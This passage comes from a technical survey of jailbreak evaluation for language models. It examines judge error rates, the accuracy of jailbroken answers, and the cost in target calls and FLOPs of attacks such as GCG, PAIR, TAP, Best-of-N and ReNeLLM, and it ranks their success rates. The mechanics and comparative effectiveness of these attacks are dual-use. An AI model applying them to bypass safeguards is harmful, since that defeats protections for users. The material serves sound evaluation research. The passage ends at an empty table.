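Chao and colleagues accepted Llama Guard's many misses because they thought it was worse to count harmless answers as successes, and because anyone can run Llama Guard. The test had only about 50 harmless answers, so a false positive rate of 7% means three or four mistakes.

If p is the true success rate, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, a judge reports on average

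$$\hat{p} = (1-\mathrm{FNR})\,p + \mathrm{FPR}\,(1-p).$$

If an attack produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are jailbreaks, Llama Guard finds 53 of them and wrongly counts 63 of the 900 harmless answers, which gives a success rate of 11.6%. This is close to the true 10% only because the two errors nearly cancel out, and more than half of the answers it counts are harmless. If a second attack produces 800 jailbreaks in 1,000 answers, Llama Guard finds 424 and wrongly counts 14 harmless answers, which gives 43.8%. The keyword rule would give 29.1% and 71.8% for the two attacks. The second attack is eight times as successful as the first, but it would appear less than four times as successful with Llama Guard and about two and a half times as successful with the keyword rule.

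Solving the equation for p gives a corrected success rate, but only if the error rates come from similar answers. The error rates in the table don't fit PAIR's results. A judge that misses 47% of jailbreaks can count at most 53% of single answers as successes. PAIR can exceed this limit, with a reported 88% on Vicuna, because it gives the judge many answers per request. Against Claude 2.1, PAIR used all 90 target calls on each of 100 requests, and Llama Guard counted none of the 9,000 answers as jailbreaks. At a false positive rate of 7%, Llama Guard would have counted about 630. Plain refusals must be much easier to judge than the answers in the test.

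### Second opinions on AutoDAN and AdvPrompter

Liu and colleagues noticed that some target models gave off-topic answers without refusing, while others answered but added a warning that could trigger the keyword rule. They therefore reported a second success rate for the genetic AutoDAN, Recheck, which uses GPT-4 to judge whether an answer essentially responds to the request. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 97.7% with keywords to 91.7% with Recheck, and GCG's fell from 97.1% to 87.5%. On Llama-2, AutoDAN's rate rose from 60.8% to 65.6% while GCG's fell slightly, which widened AutoDAN's lead from 15 points to 22.

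The researchers also checked the judges against five people, who labelled 50 answers that GCG had drawn from Llama-2. The keyword rule and the people's majority vote each counted seven successes, or 14%, but they agreed on only 76% of the answers. They can therefore have had only one success in common, so the matching totals were a coincidence. GPT-4 agreed with the people on 90% of answers. It counted twelve successes, which must have included all seven of theirs. GPT-3.5 counted 74% of the answers as successes. Part of the excess may come from the researchers counting any answer that triggered the commercial models' content filter as a success.

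In the AdvPrompter paper, Paulus and colleagues replaced the keyword rule with StrongREJECT, using GPT-4 as the grader. At ten attempts per request, this lowered the measured success rates of AdvPrompter, GCG and the gradient-guided AutoDAN by about 10 to 15 percentage points. They report that the order of the methods stayed the same, but it changed for single attempts on Mistral-7B.

| One attempt per request | Vicuna-7B, keywords | Vicuna-7B, StrongREJECT | Mistral-7B, keywords | Mistral-7B, StrongREJECT |
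|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | 33.4% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 35.1% |
| Gradient-guided AutoDAN | 63.2% | 51.7% | 51.9% | 23.4% |
| GCG | 36.7% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 41.4% |

GCG goes from last place to first on Mistral-7B, and its success rate rises on Vicuna-7B. The two readable methods lose more than GCG on both models. A plausible reason is that a fluent suffix can change what a request means, while a gibberish one mostly doesn't, in which case keyword judges favour readable attacks.

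### Later audits

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on 596 answers that people had labelled for HarmBench. HarmBench's classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it marked as harmful were harmless. Three small prompted models were usually right when they marked an answer as harmful, but they found only 65%, 17% and 6% of the harmful ones. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of the answers were harmful. The classifier would have reported 53%, and the three prompted models 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the prompted models, so better wording might have improved their results.

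Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of counted successes that are real. This removes false positives but doesn't restore the jailbreaks that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often the attack works. In the example above, Llama Guard's precision is 46% when the true success rate is 10% and 97% when the true rate is 80%, so a precision figure measured on one set of answers can be badly wrong for another.

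*ATTCK-R* (2026) checks its judge against two human annotators on 279 conversations and estimates a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%. It puts the resulting error in the success rate at about 2.5 percentage points. By the equation above, the error is that small only when the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would be 19%. The choice of judge made a large difference here too, with F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful answers found, ranging from 62% to 86% across three models.

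Judges sometimes disagree because the answer itself is ambiguous. In an audit of 240 answers for *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters settled on a clear label for 132 and classed the rest as ambiguous or partial. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of the clear cases and Llama Guard on 102, or about 78% each. These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary answers, because the audit deliberately included many answers on which automatic judges disagreed.

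*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes the largest of these audits, with 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack, including PAIR. Four specialised judges, among them HarmBench's classifier and a later Llama Guard, did little better than chance on a balanced subset. But the researchers had labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already counted as harmful, which removed nearly all the plain refusals. The result therefore applies only to hard cases, which matter most when comparing attacks that produce many of them. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict on some requests.

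The same audit could have shown how often StrongREJECT itself is wrong, but the paper is inconsistent about what share of the answers were harmful. It counts 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, which makes 22% harmful, and then lists the harmful share as 78%. The paper also notes that the number of answers fell as the harmfulness rating rose, which supports the lower figure.

### The judge inside the loop

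A judge can be used during an attack to guide the search or decide when to stop, and afterwards to determine the success rate. PAIR, TAP and the genetic AutoDAN each used the same judge for both, so a false positive could end the search and then count as a success.

If the judge inside the loop gives a false negative, the search continues and may find another jailbreak after some extra calls. A false positive ends the search, which may then miss a real jailbreak it would have found later. This difference supports Chao and colleagues' preference for a judge with few false positives. A separate final judge would keep the wrong answer out of the success rate, but it couldn't recover the search that ended too early. As a remedy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes collecting several answers that the judge counts as successes for each request, instead of stopping at the first.

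The problem grows with the number of attempts. In one of that audit's comparisons, on a small Gemma model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. The researchers class PAIR among the attacks that don't use feedback from a judge, but in Chao and colleagues' design the attacker receives the judge's score after every attempt and could learn what the judge scores highly. The audit also found that people didn't consistently rate answers from the later stages of an attack as more harmful.

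### Technical success and effective harm

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of judges that misrepresented the difference between two models. The attacker was a group of five small language models that shared successful prompts and recombined the best ones over 15 generations. It made 225 attacks each on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, covering three harmful tasks. Claude judged GPT-4o's answers, and GPT-4o judged Claude's. One of the researchers then read every answer that the judges had counted as a success and kept only those with specific, usable means of causing harm.

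| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical success (counted by the judge) | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Effective harm (confirmed by a person) | 45.8% | 0% |
| Harmful by StrongREJECT, GPT-4o as grader | 42.7% | 11.6% |
| Harmful by StrongREJECT, fine-tuned open model as grader | 44.0% | 4.9% |

The judge counted 90 of Claude's answers as successes, but none contained usable harmful content. Many were structured refusals that followed the requested format, and others reinterpreted the task as something harmless. A company that rejected any model with a technical success rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the difference between them.

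The zero is less certain than it looks because one person read each answer once, without recording the individual decisions, and nobody read the answers that the judges had scored as failures. The 60.9% and 40.0% aren't comparable because each target had a different judge. The StrongREJECT scores are more reliable evidence of a large gap, though they include credit for some partial answers that the human reader excluded. An Anthropic model used as a third grader also ranked GPT-4o as the more harmful, but its refusals left 51 answers unscored.

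Against Claude, the attack's technical success rate rose from 6.7% to 46.7% over the 15 generations, while effective harm stayed at zero. The attacker had become better at getting answers that the judge inside the loop would count as successes, but it got none that a person would consider dangerous.

A useful answer may still add little to what someone could find elsewhere. Riegler and colleagues describe a draft scale from Anthropic that rates jailbreaks used for hacking from 0 to 4. A jailbreak gets a 0 if publicly available tools can produce an equivalent result in reasonable time.

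### Are jailbroken answers correct?

Judges and human annotators usually assess whether an answer complies, not whether its content is correct. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to count an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Riegler and colleagues cite the VENOM experiment, in which language-model judges still counted most answers as jailbreaks after researchers removed all factual content and left only a malicious tone.

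Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They took harmless mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions and made models refuse them, either through system prompt instructions or by fine-tuning. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. In a third version, they left the model unchanged and reworded school mathematics problems to mention dangerous objects, so that its ordinary safety training would make it refuse. As a control, they reworded the problems to mention unicorns and magic potions instead, and kept only those the model could solve in that form.

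They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that is lost,

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions where the jailbreak got an answer. If a model normally solves 90% of problems but only 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Refusals don't affect JailUtil, so an attack can have a high success rate and a high tax.

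PAIR and TAP caused some of the largest losses of accuracy. On school mathematics problems, PAIR reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B by up to 91%, and the largest loss in any of the mathematics tests was 92%. Filling the prompt with many examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little, so refusal training hadn't destroyed the ability to answer. PAIR probably reduces accuracy more because its attacker rewrites the problem. The attacker can drop a number or change a condition while building a story around the problem, and the target then solves a different one. Nikolić and colleagues also tried a version of PAIR that instructed the attacker to leave the original question intact.

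Mathematics problems are an especially severe test of rewriting, because changing one number makes the answer wrong. A request for a persuasive email could be reworded much more loosely and still get a useful answer, so a 91% loss on mathematics doesn't imply an equal loss on most of AdvBench.

The jailbreak tax also depends on the target model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models with five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and used the best result, as a determined attacker might. The average loss of accuracy was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning.

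None of the 28 jailbreaks needed an attacker model, so the experiment didn't include PAIR or TAP. Nineteen relied on ciphers, and a capable model loses little accuracy on these because it can decode the cipher and recover the exact question. If an attacker model leaves out a number, even a much better target can't restore it. A stronger attacker might make fewer such mistakes, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

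## Comparisons at equal cost

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate means little unless we know how many messages and how much training it required. A method that succeeds on 60% of requests with three messages each has different uses from one that needs a hundred messages, or a day of training beforehand, to reach the same rate.

### What an attack costs

An attacker pays some costs once and others for every request. For R requests, the total is roughly

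$$C = F + R\,(n_T c_T + n_A c_A + n_J c_J + g).$$

F covers the work done before the first request, such as training an attacker model or writing templates. n_T, n_A and n_J are the numbers of target, attacker and judge calls per request, and each c is the price of one such call. The last term, g, covers gradients and any other calculations the attacker runs on a copy of the target. The methods divide their costs among these terms very differently.

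| Method | Before the first request | For each request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Almost nothing | Gradients and about 256,000 evaluations of the target |
| PAIR | Instructions with examples, written by people | Up to 90 target calls, each with an attacker call and a judge call |
| TAP | Instructions, as for PAIR | Up to 400 target calls, plus attacker calls for prompts that it discards |
| Genetic AutoDAN | A hand-written seed prompt | Up to 100 rounds of scoring a population of prompts on the target |
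| AutoDAN-Turbo | A strategy library, built with up to 307,500 target calls | Fewer than seven target calls per success |
| AdvPrompter | About 16 hours of training | A second or two per prompt, and one target call per attempt |

### The inventors' own figures

The papers that introduced these methods mostly report running times. Each pair of rows in the table comes from a single paper. The A100 is an NVIDIA data-centre graphics card.

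| Method | Time per request | Other costs | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34 seconds | $0.026 in fees, 366 MB of memory | Ordinary processor, with the models running elsewhere |
| GCG | 1.8 hours | 72 GB of graphics memory | A100 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 715 seconds | – | One A100 |
| GCG | 922 seconds | – | One A100 |
| AdvPrompter, after training | 1 to 2 seconds | 16 hours 12 minutes of training | Two A100s for training |
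| Gradient-guided AutoDAN | 22.9 minutes | – | – |

The second column is not a sound basis for ranking the methods. GCG took seven times as long in one test as in the other on the same kind of card, although the quicker test allowed it twice as many steps. The slower test used a larger target, with 13 billion parameters against 7 billion for the quicker test's targets, but that explains only part of the gap. Since timings of the same method can differ this much between laboratories, a twofold difference between two methods timed in different laboratories doesn't show which is faster.

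PAIR's figures also leave out most of the hardware it uses. Chao and colleagues ran the attacker and target models through commercial APIs, so the 366 MB covers only the memory of the computer that sends the messages. The models ran on the providers' GPUs, whose cost appears only in the fee of 2.6 cents. PAIR can also run its 30 streams in parallel, which shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation.

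The most reliable of these comparisons is between the genetic AutoDAN and GCG, because the same group timed both on the same hardware. AutoDAN took 22% less time. Part of the saving came from the hand-written seed, which can shorten the search by starting it closer to a working prompt. The basic search took 838 seconds without the seed and 767 with it. None of the timings include the hours people spent writing seeds, examples and instructions.

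### Counting the failures

PAIR's reported averages cover only its successes, but someone paying for the calls also pays for the failures. If each failure uses all 90 calls, p is the success rate and q is the reported average, the cost of one success is

$$q + 90 \times \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For 100 requests to Vicuna, PAIR made 880 calls on its 88 successes and 1,080 on its 12 failures. Including the failures raises the average from 10 calls per success to about 22. The same calculation raises the figures for the other targets much more.

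| Target | ASR | Target calls per success, as reported | Target calls per success, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 121 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2,216 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 2,924 |

Jailbreaking Claude Instant takes 24 times as many queries as jailbreaking GPT-4 when failed attempts are counted, although the reported figures, which leave them out, suggest it takes fewer. The estimates for Llama-2 and Claude Instant are based on only four and three successes, respectively, so they could easily be off by a factor of two.

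The dollar costs are still small. If the $0.026 covers the ten calls in an average successful attack on Vicuna, each success costs about six cents when failed attempts are included. At the same price per call, a success on Llama-2 would cost just under $6.

GCG's figures need the same correction. Chao and colleagues list 256,000 queries per success, but GCG used that many on every request, whether or not it succeeded. Dividing by its success rate gives about 457,000 queries per success on Vicuna (56%) and 12.8 million on Llama-2 (2%). Each query takes far less computation than an ordinary target call, because GCG only calculates how probable a short opening to the answer is and doesn't generate the answer itself.

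### When training pays for itself

Paulus and colleagues claim that AdvPrompter is 800 times faster than the gradient-guided AutoDAN, which took 22.9 minutes to search for a suffix for one request. That implies about 1.7 seconds per request for AdvPrompter. The comparison is fair for the trained model, but it leaves out the 16 hours and 12 minutes needed to train it against a 7-billion-parameter target.

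In the 972 minutes AdvPrompter spent training, AutoDAN could have completed about 42 searches, one after another, at 22.9 minutes each. AdvPrompter is therefore slower for a developer with 20 requests but faster for one with 100, because AutoDAN would need 38 hours to process them. Training against a 13-billion-parameter target took 20 hours and 4 minutes, which raises the break-even point to about 53 requests.

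The comparison also depends on the number of graphics cards. AdvPrompter's training used two. If each AutoDAN search needs only one, two can run at once, and AutoDAN completes 85 searches in the time it takes to train AdvPrompter. With eight cards it completes about 340, or fewer if the training can also use all eight and finish sooner. Measured in card-hours instead of waiting time, the break-even point is 85 requests if a search uses one card and 42 if it uses two.

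On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's suffixes worked on 92.7% of the requests they were individually optimised for, while AdvPrompter needs about ten attempts at a new request to come close. AdvPrompter can write ten prompts in less than half a minute, but trying them takes ten calls to the target. A developer may also have to retrain AdvPrompter after releasing a new version of the target.

AdvPrompter compares less favorably with a universal suffix, which can also be reused for every request. Finding one took 5.6 hours with GCG and 6.0 hours with AutoDAN, about a third of AdvPrompter's training time, and applying it to a new request takes no computation. With a single attempt per request, AdvPrompter therefore takes more total time, however many requests there are. Its advantage is that it can generate many different suffixes for the same request. An attacker who wants ten different universal suffixes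 has to run ten searches, which would take 56 to 60 hours.

Paulus and colleagues also claim that their search tests 40 times fewer candidates than AutoDAN's. They compare 48 candidates for each new token with AutoDAN's 2,048 (512 in each of four rounds). But 48 is the count for a single partial suffix, and their search extends four at once, so after the first token it tests 4 × 48 = 192 candidates. The true reduction is about 10.7-fold.

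At 30 tokens, one such search needs 48 + 29 × 192 = 5,616 evaluations of the target. Training runs the search ten times for each of 312 requests, or about 17.5 million evaluations in total, about as many as GCG needs for 68 requests at its default settings. This takes about a day on the developer's own hardware, but sending that many queries through a commercial interface that reveals probabilities would be very conspicuous.

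### Best-of-N

Best-of-N, at the other extreme, needs no preparation and no attacker model. It sends the forbidden request repeatedly, with random changes to its capitals and characters each time, until the judge counts an answer as a success. It does not use refusals to adjust later attempts, but it can still work because whether a model refuses depends partly on chance and on small details of the wording.

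The successes are correspondingly hard to repeat. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that when researchers sent each successful text prompt another 100 times with ordinary random sampling, it produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, with rates of 46% on Claude Sonnet and 15% on Gemini Pro. With the randomness turned down as far as possible, a prompt tended either to work nearly every time or to fail nearly every time. The attack mostly finds prompts that succeeded by chance, whereas people can share and reuse a good universal suffix.

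How far repeated attempts can go depends on how the difficulty varies between requests. If request b has a chance p_b of succeeding on each independent attempt, then over R requests

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = 1 - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{b}(1-p_b)^N.$$

Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on half of the requests and a 1% chance on the other half. Ten attempts per request succeed on 37% of requests, and a hundred succeed on 82%. The easy requests succeed early, and the success rate then rises slowly as the hard ones succeed.

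*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes earlier studies that described this slow climb as a power law in the number of attempts. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of p_b roughly follows a bell curve, so extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law would require. As a result, the share of unsolved requests falls faster and faster as attempts accumulate. The model was fitted to at most 100 variations per request and successfully predicted results at 10,000.

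If Biroli is right, a developer who tests 100 attempts and extrapolates with a fixed power law will underestimate what an attacker can achieve with many more attempts. But most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider can't do. Biroli found the same structure with changes to characters, but tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The theory also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to PAIR, AutoDAN or GCG.

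### Eleven attacks with 100 target calls each

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest comparison at equal cost. It ran eleven black-box attacks on 200 HarmBench requests and allowed each attack at most 100 target calls per request. Every answer from the target counted towards the limit, including refusals, blocked answers and answers obtained during a warm-up. An attack stopped at its first success. Methods that needed an attacker model used Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Llama Guard 4.

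Three of the attacks use fixed, human-written templates. CodeAttack presents the request as a programming task, CipherChat encodes it, and DeepInception wraps it in nested fiction. Each attack has five to eight templates and tries each one once. GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM, like PAIR, use an attacker model. GPTFuzzer varies human-written jailbreaks, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside a ready-made scenario. The averages below cover five targets, three of which are in the table. The gpt-oss models are OpenAI's open models from 2025.

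| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | Average ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 56.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | 84.5% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| CodeAttack | 95.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
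| PAIR | 79.5% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| TAP | 91.5% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |

Eight fixed templates, using at most eight calls, beat every method in which a model searches for a jailbreak, except ReNeLLM. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single CodeAttack template succeeded on 62% of requests on the first try. Random typing errors also outperformed PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo on average. For someone who only wants an answer and doesn't care how the prompt reads, the searches mostly wasted target calls.

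The choice of judge doesn't seem to explain the templates' lead. He and colleagues also ran CodeAttack on the 100 JailbreakBench requests with two judges. On gpt-oss-120b, it succeeded on 82% of requests according to Llama Guard 4 and 76% according to GPT-4o, where only answers given the highest score counted as successes.

The result partly reflects hindsight, though, since CodeAttack and CipherChat are famous because they work. DeepInception, also written by hand, averaged only 24%, and nobody knows how many other template ideas failed before publication. He et al. acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out the labour of developing a template. The best attacks that need few target calls also don't use the readable prose that PAIR and AutoDAN were meant to produce.

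Some baselines are weaker than their inventors intended. He et al. ran PAIR as a single chain of up to 100 rounds instead of 30 short streams. They gave AutoDAN-Turbo only a brief warm-up, counted toward the same 100 calls, instead of a library built over many thousands of calls. A per-request limit inevitably disadvantages a method that does a lot of computation up front and reuses the results across many requests, and it cannot account for AdvPrompter's training.

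AutoDAN's 28% is the least informative result about the original method. Its fitness score can't be used in a black-box comparison, so He and colleagues used a reimplementation that relies on an attacker model. The reimplementation's average rose from 27.7% to 49.0% when they replaced Qwen with Mistral-7B as the attacker. The same change shifted the other six methods' averages by at most 5.1 points.

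### The limit changes the ranking

On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five target calls, and Best-of-N on 43.5%. By 100 calls, Best-of-N had overtaken TAP, 96.0% to 91.5%. The order also changed on JailbreakBench, where the success rates below are averages over the same five targets.

| Target calls allowed | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | Best-of-N | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
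| 1 | 0.8% | 16.4% | 6.8% | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| 5 | 29.8% | 36.4% | 26.6% | 27.2% | 83.8% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 45.2% | 34.4% | 38.4% | 92.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 59.6% | 44.6% | 59.6% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 54.4% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 78.6% | 99.4% |

TAP chooses its prompts more carefully, which helps when calls are limited. Best-of-N's prompts are worse on average, but it can always generate more. PAIR gains only 11 points between 30 and 100 calls, which fits the earlier evidence that long chains use calls inefficiently.

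The results differ widely between targets. Best-of-N has the highest final average because of its results on the gpt-oss models. On HarmBench it beat TAP by 34 points on the smaller one and by 48 on the larger, while TAP beat it by 30 points on GPT-4o. He and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN-Turbo did badly on gpt-oss because those models refuse in nearly the same words every time, which gives very little information to a search based on the target's replies. This probably hurt PAIR and TAP too, but Best-of-N doesn't use the replies to guide its search.

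To test how much the results depend on the choice of requests, the researchers recalculated the curves for two of the targets 2,000 times with randomly drawn sets of requests. The curves kept their general shapes, but some of the intervals overlapped. The 4.5-point gap on Llama-3.1-8B at 100 calls is a difference of nine requests out of 200, so it is much weaker evidence than the 17-point gap at five calls.

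### Saving target calls by spending attacker calls

ReNeLLM makes few calls to the target model but can need many to the attacker model. After each rewrite, a filter checks whether the prompt still reads as harmful, and if it doesn't, the attacker rewrites it again, up to ten times. A study by He and colleagues counted attacker calls separately from target calls. The next table shows what each method needed to reach a success rate of 60% or 90% on Llama-3.1-8B, with JailbreakBench requests and Qwen as the attacker.

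| Method | Target-call limit for 60% | Average attacker calls | Target-call limit for 90% | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |

To reach a 60% attack success rate, ReNeLLM needs one target call, while PAIR needs fewer than half as many attacker calls as ReNeLLM, so the better choice depends on which kind of call is scarcer. AutoDAN-Turbo and GPTFuzzer are poor choices either way, because PAIR needs fewer calls of both kinds. AutoDAN never reached 30%.

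The table overstates how many target calls PAIR uses on average. The target column gives the maximum to allow for, 13, while the attacker column gives an average that includes requests solved early. PAIR makes about one attacker call for each new prompt, so its average number of target calls must also be around seven or eight.

He and colleagues conclude that no method with an attacker model is efficient in both kinds of call. This is only barely true in a different set-up, with Llama-3.1-70B as the target, HarmBench requests and Mistral as the attacker. There, ReNeLLM reached 60% with one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR needed a limit of seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. The difference of 0.04 attacker calls is too small to be a reason to choose PAIR. The counts exclude calls to ReNeLLM's filter and to every method's judge.

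The researchers then built their own attack by removing ReNeLLM's filter and adding random changes that take little compute, and tried it on GPT-5 and other recent models. It does very well on the measure they propose, so it would be useful for someone else to run the same comparison.

### Counting computation

Two months earlier, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, had proposed a different common measure, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) an attack uses before it succeeds. The idea comes from cryptography, where a system's work factor is the amount of computation needed to break it.

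A language model with N parameters needs about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. From this, the researchers derive the cost of one step of each attack:

$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = (128+3)\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + c_{\text{template}}$$

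N_M, N_J and N_A are the numbers of parameters in the target, the judge and the attacker. L_gen is the length of the target's answer, L_J and L_A are the lengths of text that the judge and the attacker process, and L_opt is the length of the request plus GCG's suffix. GCG tests 128 candidate suffixes per step here, and the 3 accounts for its gradient calculation.

A target model with 7 billion parameters uses 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 250 = 3.5 × 10¹² FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs, to write a 250-token answer. If the request and suffix total 100 tokens, GCG's candidates and gradient take another 183 TFLOPs. A judge with 8 billion parameters that reads 2,000 tokens uses 32 TFLOPs, nine times as much as the target uses to write the answer. Judging could therefore take up most of the computation in a low-compute black-box attack, though an attacker who reads the answers in person avoids this step.

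Ehghaghi and colleagues gave each attack only ten steps and calculated the average computation per request needed to reach a 50% success rate. Their template attack picks at random from eight known tricks. The HarmBench results are below in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
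| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Tulu3-8B | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG used about ten times as much computation as PAIR and 17 times as much as the templates. The order was the same on JailbreakBench, and repeating each experiment with ten random seeds changed the figures very little. As in He and colleagues' comparison, fixed human-written templates used fewer resources than a search. The agreement gives this finding some support because the two groups used different targets, judges and units.

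The absolute figures are harder to trust. The researchers say their judge has 8 billion parameters and reads about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so judging alone should take at least 29 TFLOPs per step. Yet the templates reached 50% on Qwen2.5-7B with a total of 22.8 TFLOPs. The published totals must be based on shorter texts or leave out part of the judging.

PAIR's success rates are probably too high as well. The judge sees the attacker's latest prompt instead of the original request, so it can't detect when the attacker has drifted off topic. In one of the paper's own examples, PAIR starts with a request about illegal downloads and ten steps later asks how to share open-source software. The target answers this harmless question, and the judge counts the answer as a jailbreak.

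A model that takes more FLOPs to jailbreak is also not necessarily better at refusing. GCG uses 20 times as many FLOPs on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table as on the smallest, and Ehghaghi and colleagues treat this as evidence of greater resistance. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so GCG would use about 15 times as many FLOPs even if it needed the same number of steps. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model resists it.

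The measure is useful for comparisons within one model family. The developers of Tulu 3 published versions of the model from several stages of its training. After the stage in which it learned from example answers, neither GCG nor PAIR reached 50% in ten steps, and the templates needed 52.4 TFLOPs. By the end of training, the templates needed only 25.7 TFLOPs. The model's size hadn't changed, so it must have become easier to jailbreak. The researchers also found that the compute needed to reach 50% on a single model can differ about fivefold between kinds of harmful request.

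### FLOPs or target calls?

The case for counting FLOPs is that it puts different kinds of attack on one scale. Gradients, attacker calls and judge calls can all be measured this way, and the count doesn't depend on the graphics card or on how many requests run at once. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs can be converted to energy, time or money by multiplying by a suitable factor.

He and colleagues object that FLOPs and target calls aren't interchangeable. An attacker can rent more computers, but a provider may limit the number of messages or suspend the account after repeated harmful requests. The provider can't see computation on the attacker's own machine. Companies also don't publish the size of their closed models, so outsiders can always count target calls but can only guess at the FLOPs.

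Counting FLOPs and counting target calls give different results for a transferred attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen2.5-0.5B and sent them to Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests. The FLOP count includes the whole search on the small model, while the count of target calls includes only the final messages sent to Qwen3-8B.

Counting target calls also has a flaw, because it ignores how long each call is. He et al. let ordinary models write up to 1,024 tokens and reasoning models up to 3,072, and both count as one call. The more useful measure depends on who is using it. A provider worried about outsiders should count target calls, since it can see and limit them. A developer testing its own model doesn't need to avoid detection, so it mainly cares about the total cost.

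In October 2026, Menon and Cheng tried to build the number of target calls into the success rate itself. Their *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, which shares its main title with a paper about disagreements between judges, gives each request the score

$$Z = \max\left\{0,\; S - c\left(\frac{K}{N}\right)^2\right\}.$$

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, K is the number of target calls after the first, and N is the maximum allowed. With c set to 0.2, a success on the first call scores 1, a success halfway to the limit scores 0.95, and a success at the limit scores 0.8. The discounted success rate is the average score over all requests.

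The comparison covers GCG with 250 steps, PAIR with 20, and PAP, which rewrites the request once using a persuasion technique. The table gives the ordinary success rate on JailbreakBench and then the discounted rate.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|
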